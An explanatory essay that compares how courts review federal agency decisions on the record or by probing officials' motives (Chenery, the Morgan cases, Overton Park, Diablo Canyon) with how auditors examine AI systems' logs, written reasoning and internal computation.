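# Judging Decisions by the Record or by the Mind Behind Them: Morgan, Overton Park and the Auditing of AI

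## Two ways to examine a decision

A reviewer can check a past decision in two broad ways. The first is to study the record, meaning the papers the decision-maker had and the reasons they gave at the time, and ask whether it supports the decision. The second is to try to find out what actually moved the decision-maker. American courts that review federal officials nearly always take the first approach, and turn to the second only after a strong showing of bad faith. Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar choice. They can work from a system's inputs and outputs, or they can examine the computation in between.

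Suppose a farmer applies to a federal agency for a disaster payment after a flood. An official refuses, explaining by letter that the crop loss fell below the 35 percent the program requires. The file contains the application, an inspector's estimate, some photographs and the program's rules. A reviewer who works from the record checks whether the estimate supports the official's figure, whether the rules set that threshold, and whether the official overlooked the photographs. A reviewer who wants to know what moved the official asks whether a supervisor told staff to refuse everyone in that county because money was short, or whether the official disliked the farmer. A refusal can pass one of these reviews and fail the other. The inspector's figures may fully support a refusal the official made out of spite, and the file may contradict the letter even when the official had no bad motive.

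### What a court reviews

Congress creates federal agencies by statute and gives each a job. Agencies issue rules that bind the public, bring enforcement cases, and decide who gets a benefit or a license, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). The main statute for challenging their decisions is the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress passed in 1946, after the New Deal had greatly enlarged the federal bureaucracy.

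Courts reviewing an agency's decision rely mainly on section 706 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Scope of review* (2011). Under it, a court can order an agency to act when the agency has unlawfully failed to, and can set aside what an agency has done on any of six grounds. Three of these are that the agency violated the Constitution, exceeded its authority under a statute, or skipped a required procedure. Two concern the facts, one for cases where the agency held a formal hearing and the other for cases where the court tries the facts afresh. The sixth, which covers most disputes about an agency's judgment, is that the decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law."

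The "arbitrary and capricious" test is mostly about reasoning. The Supreme Court set it out in 1983 in *State Farm*, a case on car safety equipment. An agency fails if it relies on factors Congress did not mean it to weigh, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that its own evidence contradicts, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. In 2011, for example, the Court rejected an immigration board's policy on which residents facing removal could ask for relief. The board had based the policy on a comparison between parts of the statute, and the Congressional Research Service explains that this comparison had no connection to whether anyone ought to be removed. Judges may not overturn a decision merely because they disagree with it. The *State Farm* list does not include sincerity, so the official in the flood case passes if the reasons are good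 and the file supports them.

Section 706 also requires the court to review "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party." Lawyers first took those words to refer to formal hearings, which produce a transcript and exhibits. The Supreme Court later applied them to informal decisions as well, which leave only the papers people happened to handle, so the agency has to assemble those papers into an administrative record. In 2013 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that the record for a new rule include the material the agency considered, meaning material that someone with real responsibility for the rule looked at to judge its significance. That includes a study this person read and disagreed with, but not a paper that staff passed over while searching a file drawer. An official then certifies the contents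 to the court.

The court reviews the decision only on that record, without new evidence, a restriction lawyers call the record rule. A judge who had more or less information than the official would in effect be reviewing a different decision.

### The *Chenery* rule

An agency's stated reasons bind it in a way that a court's or a legislature's do not. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize a utility holding company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, openly and without fraud. Under the plan then proposed, those shares would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The SEC made the managers give the shares up at cost plus 4 percent interest. Its stated reason was that courts had long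 forbidden people in positions of trust to trade this way.

The justices found that courts had established no such rule. The SEC's lawyers then made a better argument, that the agency's long experience with reorganizations showed how much power managers hold over them and how easily they could abuse it. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, accepted that the SEC could have acted on that basis, but it had not, so the Court would not uphold the order. Congress had given this judgment to the SEC, and a court that supplied the missing reason would be making the judgment itself. In practice, this rules out what lawyers call post hoc rationalization, a justification made up after the decision, usually for litigation.

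The SEC reconsidered the case and reached the same result, relying this time on its experience and the standards in its own statute. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order and added that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at them. These requirements do not apply to Congress or to lower courts. As Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes for reasons Congress never gave, and an appeals court can affirm a judgment that a trial judge reached on the wrong theory.

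Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in 1943 with two colleagues, thought the Court was sending the case back only so that the SEC could use more words. The outcome gives his complaint some force, since the managers ended up in the same position as before. It also exposes a gap in the rule. *Chenery* holds an agency to the ground it gave, but does not require a court to ask whether that ground persuaded the commissioners or whether they chose the result first and then looked for a reason that would survive review.

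Not every mistake sends a case back to the agency. Section 706 has a harmless-error clause, and how it fits with *Chenery* is unsettled. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) covers the latest attempt to reconcile them, a unanimous Supreme Court ruling on the refusal of marketing approval for flavored e-cigarettes. An agency need not redo a decision when the error had no bearing on the decision's procedure or substance. But as the article explains, proof that the agency would have reached the same result anyway may not be enough, and the justices declined to give a complete answer.

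### What courts take on trust

All of this assumes that the agency is telling the truth about its record and its reasons. Courts apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume that officials "have properly discharged their official duties," as the Supreme Court put it in 1926, unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. According to *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025), a paper for Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law program, courts presume that the agency followed the process it describes, that its record is complete, and that its stated reasons are genuine, but not that the decision was reasonable or lawful.

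The presumption keeps small errors in a large file from stopping an agency's work. It also protects officials from having to testify, a protection the Supreme Court had already developed in the *Morgan* cases before the 1946 Act. To overcome the presumption, a challenger needs strong evidence, such as public statements by officials that contradict the agency's explanation, a decision made at unusual speed, or the resignation of career staff in protest. The judge may then order the agency to add to its record, or allow extra-record discovery, which can include sworn questioning of officials under the exception the Court recognized in *Overton Park* in 1971. Kranz concedes that no single test explains all the cases.

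This kind of trust has weakened. By March 2026, Just Security, a law and policy site, had identified 90 cases since the start of the second Trump administration in which courts distrusted the government's factual statements. That count leaves out the cases in which judges believed the government, so it doesn't measure how common distrust was. But McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo (2026), in *Federal Judges Chastise Trump’s Justice Department for “Unlawful,” “Unethical” and “Unseemly” Conduct*, found frustration with the department among judges nominated by presidents of both parties. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, sees an urgent need to protect the presumption, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025).

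In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* on the president's attempt to fire a governor of the Federal Reserve. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* (2026) reads the ruling as allowing judges to look behind a president's stated reasons. It acknowledges a narrower reading, in which the Court required serious cause for the firing but did not approve any inquiry into motive.

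Even an honest and complete record leaves out some papers, because the deliberative process privilege lets the government withhold internal advice and discussion that came before a decision. The Justice Department's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* describes a 2021 case in which two wildlife agencies had drafted opinions concluding that a proposed environmental rule would jeopardize protected species. The agencies never approved the drafts, the rule changed, and in their final opinion they found no jeopardy. When the Sierra Club requested the drafts under the Freedom of Information Act, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the agencies could withhold them. The agencies wrote nothing later about the earlier version of the rule, but they had never settled on the drafts as their position. SCOTUSblog's *Court favors deliberative process privilege protections over FOIA transparency goals*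 gives the usual justification for the privilege, which is that the public gains more from frank advice inside an agency than it loses by not reading that advice.

The Administrative Conference of the United States found that, in litigation, some agencies list the documents they withhold, while others leave them out of the record without saying so. The agency assembles the record, the court presumes it is complete, and the privilege covers many of the documents most likely to reveal a different motive. Boyer argues in *Expanding the Administrative Record* that this arrangement rewards an agency for leaving out whatever would cast doubt on its official reason.

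### What an AI decision leaves behind

Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Suppose the farm agency gives the flood application to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and the model recommends refusal. An investigator could then look for evidence in four layers.

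The output is the recommendation and any accompanying explanation. The log is the stored trace of what the system received, wrote and did, including the agency's instructions, the farmer's documents and a query to a database of county crop yields. A log exists only if someone chose to keep one, and it holds only what they decided to include.

Many current models also produce a long stretch of text before the answer. In the flood case, this text might include a review of the program's rules, a calculation of the percentage of the crop lost, and a statement that the photographs do not match the inspector's estimate. Researchers call this text the chain of thought; a plainer name is written reasoning. It belongs with the record because the model produces it by the same process as the answer, though it is easy to mistake for a view of the model's internals. It can affect the outcome, because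 the model takes in its own earlier text as it generates more. But a sentence about the photographs does not prove that the photographs made any difference to the decision.

The internal computation is the calculation that produces all this text. The model converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers and passes them through many stages of arithmetic, using billions of values fixed during training. Each pass produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The numbers in the middle stages have no labels, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent.

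In a black-box audit, the auditor has only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor might submit the same flood claim a hundred times under different names and compare the refusals. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, for instance by recording the intermediate numbers while the model processes the claim, changing some of them, and checking whether the recommendation changes. Reading a log doesn't require access to the internals, even if the log includes written reasoning.

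| | An official's refusal | An AI system's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Decision letter | Output |
| Materials | Administrative record | Log |
| Reasons | Explanation at the time of the decision | Explanation in the output; written reasoning |
| What moved the decider | The official's mind | Internal computation |
| How a reviewer gets at it | Testimony and documents | Measurement, alteration and reruns |

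The parallel is loosest in the last two rows. Nobody can observe the official's mind, so a lawyer has to infer the motive from old emails or from sworn answers by someone with an imperfect memory and an interest in being believed. An auditor can record every number in a model's computation. Given the same version of the model, the same input and the same random settings, the auditor can also rerun the decision, then change the farmer's county and run it again, which a court cannot do with an official.

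That advantage depends on practical matters, such as whether the agency saved the exact version of the model and whether the company that built it allows access. An honest official can state a motive in one sentence, but an auditor with a full set of measurements still has to interpret billions of unlabeled numbers to explain the decision.

The comparison in the row on reasons is also less exact than it looks. An agency's letter commits the agency to the reasons it gives, and *Chenery* holds the agency to them, but a model's written reasoning commits nobody. That reasoning is part of the record, but it comes before the decision, like the staff memos that the deliberative process privilege lets an agency withhold.

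Caputo would apply the record approach to AI by extending the administrative record to include a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Caputo also suggests, more speculatively, that interpretability and related research may one day let reviewers verify the substance of a decision in ways that were never possible with human officials.

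## The case for judging officials on the record alone

The mental-process bar, the rule against questioning officials about how they reached a decision, took its modern form in a dispute over livestock commissions in Kansas City. The strongest version of the argument for it is that a court can do its whole job without knowing an official's private thoughts. A decision should stand if the official followed the required procedure, the stated reasons are lawful and the record supports them. Otherwise it should fall, and the official's motive makes no difference in either case. Questioning the official would take time and damage goodwill without changing the result.

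That argument works only if the record contains enough information for a court to judge the decision. The cases that established the rule are a fair test of this, because in several of them someone had already asked the questions the rule forbids and received answers.

### Judges, jurors and tax assessors

The protection began with judges. Daniel Fayerweather, who died in 1890, wanted most of his fortune of more than $5 million to go to colleges, although New York law limited such gifts to half of an estate. His widow and nieces signed releases giving up their claims in return for payments. When several colleges sued for the money, the nieces and the widow's executors answered that the releases had been obtained by fraud. The trial judge ruled for the colleges without making any finding about the alleged fraud. About six years later, in a new federal lawsuit, the same judge testified that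 he had never considered whether the releases were valid.

In *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court set that testimony aside. The justices reasoned that a judgment implies every finding needed to support it, and that the parties have a right to rely on it. They would accept outside evidence only of "open and tangible facts," which both sides can contest, and nobody can contest a judge's account of what he was thinking six years earlier. So they treated the judge as having decided a question he swore he had ignored. This was less harsh than it sounds, because a state appeals court had reviewed all the evidence and found nothing to support the fraud claim, and New York's highest court had let that ruling stand.

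The next case involved officials on Nebraska's tax board, which valued the state's railroads in 1904. Two of the railroads sued, alleging that the board, frightened by public anger, had decided in advance to add about $19 million to railroad assessments and had then pretended to calculate the figures. They were accusing the board of pretext, which means giving a reason that is not the real one. At trial, the railroads' lawyers cross-examined the board members, including the governor, on how their minds had worked.

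Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called this cross-examination "wholly improper" in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railway Company v. Babcock* (1907). He thought a judge's immunity might be greater than a tax board's, and he compared the board's members to jurors and arbitrators, whom nobody may call to explain a verdict. He also pointed out that the board kept a record, so the railroads could have asked for a ruling on a particular deduction and had any refusal written down. Holmes still treated the board's honesty as open to question. The trial judge had heard evidence on the charge of political pressure and rejected the charge, and Holmes saw no good reason to disagree. Since nobody had pressed an objection to the cross-examination, the justices considered the testimony anyway.

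A week later Holmes gave officials more protection. A white man who had married a Wichita woman claimed 160 acres as an adopted member of her tribe, and the Secretary of the Interior rejected the claim. The Secretary's letter appeared to accept the adoption but assumed that it needed the Indian Office's approval. Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, said that even if the reasons in the letter were bad, a court could not assume they were the Secretary's only reasons, or "make an inquisition into his mental processes" to check the others. A judge therefore could not hold the Secretary to the reasons he had written down.

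*Chenery* removed half of that protection in 1943 by binding agencies to the grounds they state. The modern case for the mental-process bar depends on *Chenery*, because without it an official could give a bad reason, claim to have had better ones, and refuse to discuss them.

### Eleven years in the Kansas City stockyards

Market agencies at the stockyards bought and sold livestock for a commission. The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to cap their rates after a "full hearing." The department opened an inquiry in April 1930. In June 1933 Secretary Henry Wallace, who had taken office after the evidence closed, ordered lower rates. The agencies filed fifty lawsuits, alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him. The trial court struck out that allegation and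 later upheld the order. In the meantime, it let the agencies keep charging the old rates and held the difference until the dispute ended.

The agencies won the first appeal, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Wallace had stated in his order that he followed the proper procedure, but the justices held that this statement did not settle the question. If only an assistant had heard and considered the case, the order was void, and the agencies were entitled to try to prove it. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Under this principle, an examiner could take the evidence and staff could sift it, but the person who made the decision had to consider it.

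So the case went back, and Wallace answered written questions and testified. When he took office, the record already held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits. He dipped into these occasionally to get the gist, and he read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home. He also met several times with the department's solicitor and officials of its Bureau of Animal Industry, who had drafted 180 findings. Wallace signed the findings after changing a few rates. Asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said it very definitely was, and then described it as his "own independent reactions to the findings of the men" in the Bureau.

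In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court avoided deciding whether this amounted to considering the evidence. Hughes agreed with the government that a court should not probe the Secretary's mental processes "if he gave the hearing which the law required." The Court found instead that Wallace had not given that hearing, because the Bureau, which had acted as the prosecutor, wrote the findings and discussed them privately with him. The agencies first saw the findings when the order arrived, and the government had never filed a brief or spelled out its claims. Hughes observed that if a trial judge let one side draft the findings in private, an appeals court would not hesitate to throw out the result. The Court voided the order because the hearing was unfair.

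Five weeks later, the line between an official's procedure, which a court may examine, and his thinking, which it may not, looked less clear. The government asked for a rehearing, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused in an unsigned opinion. The opinion relied on Wallace's "frank disclosure," which indicated that he had not made the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence. It also credited the testimony of Wallace and his associates with revealing what had happened, including who wrote the findings. That testimony, which exposed the defect that invalidated the order, came from the kind of questioning the justices would soon forbid.

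By now the trial court was holding more than half a million dollars. In 1937 Wallace and the agencies had agreed on higher rates for the future, but nobody had settled who should get the money from earlier years. The trial court ordered it paid to the agencies. In 1939, in the third appeal, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order and told the trial court to keep the money until Wallace determined what rates would have been reasonable between 1933 and 1937. The trial court had to divide the fund fairly, and the Secretary was in the best position to find the facts.

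A month later Wallace issued his new order, which set the same rates as in 1933. The agencies objected that he had ignored changes in the market and that his letter to the *New York Times* attacking the 1938 ruling showed bias. Over the government's protest, the trial court let them depose Wallace, and he then appeared at the trial. The lawyers questioned him at length about how he had reached his conclusions, how much of the record he had studied and how, and how he had consulted his subordinates. They stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum from one of his own officials, who had read the proposed order and urged points in the agencies' favor. The trial court threw the order out.

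The fourth appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court was *United States v. Morgan* (1941). Attorney General Robert Jackson argued that the record was regular on its face and that the trial court had relied heavily on testimony it should never have compelled. The agencies answered that the law entitled them to a hearing before the Secretary himself, and that he had not given them one.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, upheld the order. He concluded from Wallace's written findings that the Secretary had considered the changes since 1933, such as the growing number of animals that arrived by truck in small lots. He also held that the letter to the newspaper did not disqualify Wallace, because someone with strong views can still judge a case fairly. Frankfurter wrote that Cabinet officers are "not assumed to be flabby creatures, any more than judges are."

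Frankfurter turned to the testimony only after that. He thought it showed that Wallace had handled an enormous record much as a judge would, but that "the Secretary should never have been subjected to this examination." He reasoned that the rate proceeding resembled a court case, and that questioning a judge in this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility." He cited *Fayerweather* against questioning judges and *Babcock* against questioning officials. He concluded that courts and agencies are partners in doing justice and should respect each other's independence.

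Lawyers usually cite this passage as the source of the mental-process bar, though it is a slightly odd foundation. Frankfurter introduced it as a matter "not touching the validity of the order," so he had already decided the case without it. He also quoted the 1938 sentence about mental processes without its last clause, which required the Secretary to give a lawful hearing first. The omission makes the protection look automatic, when the full sentence gives it only to an official who has followed the procedure.

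Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, thought it "plain" that Wallace had not considered the agencies' increased costs, and he did not need Wallace's testimony to reach that conclusion. The new order had the same rates as the old one and, with one trivial exception, the same cost figures to the fourth decimal place. Yet Wallace had approved higher rates in 1937 because conditions had changed. Frankfurter replied, using the same record, that the old scale already allowed more per animal on smaller lots, and that setting rates for an uncertain future is a different task from judging the past.

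This exchange is some of the best evidence for the record approach. Roberts used only documents to make a serious case that an official had ignored something important, and the majority had to answer it with details from the findings. But the documents did not show whether Wallace had really considered the new evidence or had just reissued his old order with better paperwork.

### A duty that is hard to prove

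The first and last *Morgan* decisions are in tension. The 1936 decision makes an order's validity depend on whether the decision-maker considered the evidence, but the 1941 decision rules out the most direct way to prove it.

In the flood claim, the law might require a senior official to consider every appeal personally. The official might then sign three hundred refusals in one afternoon without opening a file, while stating in each letter that they had reviewed the evidence. Under the 1936 decision, the farmer may try to disprove that statement, but under the 1941 decision, the farmer's lawyer may not ask the official what happened.

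One way to reconcile them is to separate acts from thoughts. Whether the official opened the file is an open and tangible fact, in the language of *Fayerweather*, unlike how much weight the official gave to the photographs. I think most people would find that distinction sensible, but it doesn't match what Frankfurter condemned. The questions put to Wallace included some about acts, such as how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted.

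The other way is for courts to apply the presumption of regularity and assume that the official did the required reading. The official still has a duty to read, but the farmer needs some luck to find the evidence to enforce it, such as a time stamp, a stray email or a former employee who is willing to talk. The bad-faith exception may eventually let the farmer question the official, but only after a strong showing based on other evidence.

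Defenders of the bar can accept this and say that the duty still guides conscientious officials, and that if the stated reasons are sound, it hardly matters how long the official spent on the file. By making the second point, though, they give up part of the 1936 decision, under which an order is void if the wrong person considered it, even if the evidence fully supports it.

### The Diablo Canyon transcripts

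Wallace's testimony took a Cabinet officer away from his work and depended on his memory. Neither problem arose in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1986), a D.C. Circuit case about the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. When construction began, the plans assumed that no major earthquake fault lay closer than about eighteen miles. According to the court, oil exploration then revealed one within three miles. In August 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a full-power license for the plant and refused to hold a hearing on how an earthquake might hamper the emergency response to a radiation accident that the earthquake had not caused.

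The Commission's public reason was that the coincidence was too unlikely to plan for. It put the chance of any earthquake in the same week as an unrelated emergency at one in 6.5 million. Local residents challenged the license and offered the judges transcripts of a closed meeting of the commissioners. The judges could have read them without anyone having to testify or remember anything.

A three-judge panel declined to do so in 1984. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Deukmejian v. NRC* lists among the panel's reasons that the residents' charges of bad faith rested on inference, and that such charges are easy to make and hard to review. Judge Patricia Wald disagreed. She thought that, given the plant's troubled history and the specific, credible allegations, the judges should at least have read the transcripts in private. In the D.C. Circuit's *Deukmejian v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*,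 she called the refusal "an abdication of this court's responsibility to provide meaningful judicial review."

The full court reheard the case and ruled for the Commission again in 1986. Judge Robert Bork wrote that challengers must first show bad faith or improper behavior with independent evidence. The residents had not done so, and they could not use the transcripts themselves to justify opening them. Bork allowed that some cases might justify examining an agency's deliberations, but he wanted such cases to be rare so that officials could speak frankly.

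Judge Abner Mikva agreed with the outcome but not with that test. Under his alternative, described in the Environmental Law Reporter's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986), judges could read the transcripts privately, but only after a challenger had alleged bad faith with strong support in the record, in sworn statements and in specific references to the transcripts. Wald and three colleagues dissented on the earthquake question. They argued that emergency planning rules already assume an accident, so the Commission should have considered how likely an earthquake was, not how likely an earthquake and an accident were together. The D.C. Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. U.S. Nuc. Reg* (1986) shows that only three of the other eight judges joined Bork's opinion in full, so his strict test had less support than the phrase "en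 banc," meaning a decision of the full court, might suggest.

Staff of a House subcommittee did read the transcripts of four closed meetings. Before the full court ruled, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Sessions on Diablo Plant Hinted Illegal* reported the staff's conclusion that the commissioners had rejected their own lawyers' advice to hold a public hearing because of what a delay would cost. The staff also agreed with one commissioner, James Asselstine, that his colleagues had relied on secret, anonymous information. The staff were reporting to a chairman who openly criticized the Commission, and no court tested their conclusions. The other commissioners maintained that the plant was built soundly enough to need no further earthquake precautions.

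But if the staff read the transcripts correctly, the Commission had one reason in public and another in private, and no one could have learned this from the public record. A defender of the bar would reply that the full court found the public reason good enough, so the private one did not matter. That reply has some force where the law compels a result, but here the Commission was exercising judgment about what safety required. It is not obvious that an agency may refuse a hearing to save a utility money if it can also cite a small probability.

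### Six reasons for the bar

The cases offer several separate reasons for leaving officials' thinking alone, and they are not equally good.

Frankfurter wanted to protect the independence of each branch. If a judge could summon a Cabinet officer to defend his reasoning, the officer would be answering to the judge, and the two branches would no longer deal with each other as equals. His argument is weakest where it compares officials to judges, because a judge is supposed to have no stake in the case, while Wallace ran the department that was prosecuting it. Frankfurter also relied on the rate proceeding's resemblance to a court case, so his argument is harder to apply to an official who cancels a grant or chooses the route of a highway. Holmes's comparison with jurors is flawed because agencies have to give reasons and jurors don't.

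Candor was the main concern in the Diablo Canyon case. Officials who expect a judge to read their discussions may stop raising doubts or floating bad ideas, which will make their decisions worse. Mikva and Wald proposed that judges read the transcripts privately and release nothing unless they found misconduct. That would reduce the harm but not remove it, because officials at a meeting cannot know whether a judge will later find something worth releasing. The judges argued without data about how much people really hold back.

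The burden of questioning officials is easier to see. A federal agency makes many decisions, and nearly everyone who loses can imagine a bad motive. Holmes complained in the U.S. Supreme Court's tax case that people often allege fraud without appreciating the responsibility involved. If an accusation were enough to make an official testify, senior officials would spend much of their time testifying. But this burden supports a fairly demanding filter on questioning more than a complete ban. The argument also hardly applies to documents that already exist. The judges could have read the Diablo Canyon transcripts in a few hours, whereas engineers and other professionals had spent more than two million hours rechecking the plant's design.

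Another argument is that Congress gave the Secretary the job of weighing uncertain costs against the public interest when setting stockyard rates. The U.S. Supreme Court worried in 1941 that close re-examination of the evidence would turn a contest before the Secretary into one before the courts. A judge who picks through an official's thinking is likely to end up correcting it. Yet the same premise can support the opposite conclusion. If Wallace merely signed what the Bureau gave him, the person Congress chose had not made the decision. If cost drove the Diablo Canyon vote when the law called for a judgment about safety, the Commission had not done its job. In such cases a court has to find out what happened in order to respect Congress's choice.

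*Fayerweather* adds that testimony about a decision-maker's reasoning is unreliable, because memories fade, witnesses have reasons to flatter themselves, and the other side has no way to check. Even an honest answer may not help much. Wallace was by all accounts candid, but his remark about independent reactions to other people's findings leaves it unclear who decided. This objection is strong against testimony given years later but weak against transcripts, emails and memos from the time. Courts in other fields also routinely decide what people intended, for example in criminal trials and discrimination suits, despite the same difficulties.

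The last reason is that a court has a simpler remedy, which is to send the decision back. The leading case is *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, had rejected an application for a new bank in South Carolina with a very short explanation. An appeals court found the explanation inadequate and ordered a trial at which a judge would consider the application afresh. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that review should focus on "the administrative record already in existence." The Comptroller had explained, if curtly, that the town did not need another bank. If the record did not support that finding, the court should cancel the decision and return it to him. The justices did allow sworn statements or testimony when an agency has explained too little for a court to review its decision, but only to obtain the missing explanation.

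Sending a case back keeps the decision with the agency, avoids a trial about motives, and forces the agency to commit to reasons that a court can test. This works well when the problem is a missing explanation or a skipped step, but poorly against pretext, because the same people write the second explanation, knowing what the court wants to read. In *Chenery*, the SEC reached the same result on its second try. Wallace reopened the stockyards case, admitted new evidence, wrote new findings and arrived at the same rates. Neither outcome proves bad faith, since an honest official who was right the first time would do the same.

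## The case for looking behind the record on a strong showing of bad faith

Under federal law, a court may question the officials responsible for a decision if they gave no reasons at the time, or if a challenger first makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. Supporters of this middle position accept most of the case for the mental-process bar, but they argue that testing a stated reason is worthwhile only if the official acted on it. If the reason is a pretext, the court has reviewed something that played no part in the decision.

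### A highway through a Memphis park

Overton Park covers 342 acres near the center of Memphis, including a zoo, a nine-hole golf course and 170 acres of forest. In the 1950s planners routed Interstate 40 through it. The six-lane road would cut the zoo off from the rest of the park and destroy 26 acres. Judge Celebrezze, who later wrote an appeals court opinion in the dispute, described a 3.7-mile extension with 4,000 feet inside the park.

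In 1966 and 1968 Congress passed statutes that let the Secretary of Transportation fund a highway through a public park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. Secretary John Volpe gave final approval to the Memphis route and design in November 1969. Neither he nor his predecessor, who had endorsed the route the year before, explained why no other route would do.

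Residents and conservation groups sued, alleging that Volpe had left the decision to the Memphis City Council. They asked to depose a former Federal Highway Administrator who had told a Senate subcommittee about a meeting with the council. The government answered with affidavits, written for the lawsuit, indicating that Volpe had made the decision himself and had good grounds for it. Two lower courts accepted the affidavits and refused the deposition because they believed the mental-process bar prohibited it.

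In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court reversed those rulings in an opinion by Justice Thurgood Marshall, who read the statutes strictly. A road through a park is nearly always cheaper, because the public already owns the land, and less disruptive, because nobody lives there. If the Secretary could weigh those advantages equally against the park, the statutes would accomplish nothing. Marshall therefore held that the Secretary could approve the route only if the alternatives presented unique problems.

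Marshall wrote that the affidavits were post hoc rationalizations and not the "whole record" that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review. The trial court had to examine the file that was before the Secretary when he decided. Because that file might not show what the Secretary had considered, Marshall added two rules about questioning officials. If officials made no findings at the time, the court may require them to testify, although it should usually avoid this and may accept new written findings if it reads them critically. If they did make findings, as the Secretary of Agriculture had in *Morgan*, a challenger may question them only after making a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior."

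The rule about bad faith did not decide *Overton Park*. Volpe had made no findings, so the challengers did not need to show bad faith. Justice Clarence Thomas later cited two scholars, Aram Gavoor and Steven Platt, who complain that the exception has no basis in the text of the Act and that neither side had briefed it. Their criticism has merit, but it also applies to the bar on probing officials' mental processes, which the Act does not mention and which rests on a passage in *Morgan* that was also unnecessary to the decision.

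Justice Hugo Black, joined by Justice William Brennan, would have sent the case straight back to Volpe. He found "not one word" in the record showing that the Secretary had tried to obey Congress. Justice Harry Blackmun offered a more innocent explanation, that the record was thin because several officials had made the decisions over more than a decade and Congress had changed the law partway through.

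The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court construes Parkland Statutes and delineates role of courts* (1971) complained that judges had too often relied on a decision-maker's assurance that he had considered only proper factors. An agency committed to building highways can always find a respectable reason for building one, so a test based on that assurance "is no test at all." This criticism also creates a difficulty for Marshall's solution, because a court that distrusts an official's affidavit needs some reason to believe him on the witness stand.

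### What the hearing found

The case went back to Judge Bailey Brown, whose decision in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1972) shows what such an inquiry can involve. The government took more than four months to file the administrative record. Volpe never made formal findings, so Brown let the challengers ask officials about their reasoning. The hearing took twenty-five trial days and included 240 exhibits.

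In an affidavit and a deposition, Volpe said he remembered considering other routes. Brown found the evidence "overwhelming" that he had not considered them. The department's own lawyers had argued that Volpe did not need to approve the route because earlier officials already had. The Solicitor General had told the Supreme Court that the 1969 decision approved a design and not a route. The assistant secretary who often advised Volpe on parkland questions testified that he was never asked to investigate alternatives and thought the matter was closed. No document in the file showed that Volpe had considered and rejected another route, and even his press release quoted the assistant secretary as saying that the route "had previously been determined."

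Brown concluded that Volpe, who took office after his predecessor had approved the route and the state had cleared much of the land, had doubted that he had the power to choose another. Brown did not accuse Volpe of lying. He added that even if Volpe had considered alternatives, he must have applied a looser standard than the one the Supreme Court later set. The judge sent the route decision back but let the design stand.

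Brown's assessment of the file is the most useful part of the ruling for defenders of the middle position. He thought a Secretary applying the correct standard could reasonably have concluded from it either that there was an alternative or that there was none. A court that asked only whether the record could support the road might therefore have upheld a judgment that the Secretary had never made.

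But the hearing also supports one argument for the bar. Two years after the decision, Volpe misremembered the central point, which is what the Supreme Court in *Fayerweather* had feared from such testimony. Brown discovered this by comparing Volpe's account with those of his subordinates and with documents, several of them public. Questioning officials worked here because the judge could check the answers, and it would have worked badly if Volpe had been the only witness.

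In his second decision, in January 1973, Volpe refused to approve the road because he could not find that there was no feasible and prudent alternative. Six days earlier, his highway officials had sent him a 457-page environmental statement and concluded that there was none. Brown (1973), in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe*, thought the refusal was an evasion. He ruled that a Secretary who rejects a park route must find that an alternative exists and name it, so that the state can challenge the finding in court. An appeals court reversed him in April 1974, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Brinegar* (1974). The state's transportation department later suggested a tunnel, which raised the estimated cost to as much as $320 million. Tennessee Magazine reports that the department gave up the park route in January 1981.

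Sending a case back can change the outcome. In the stockyard and utility-manager cases it had produced the same answer with better documentation, but in Memphis the same Secretary reached the opposite result. We cannot attribute that change to the testimony alone, because by 1973 Volpe also had to consider the Supreme Court's stricter reading of the statute, a new environmental law and new noise standards. The stricter reading alone might have been enough to stop the road.

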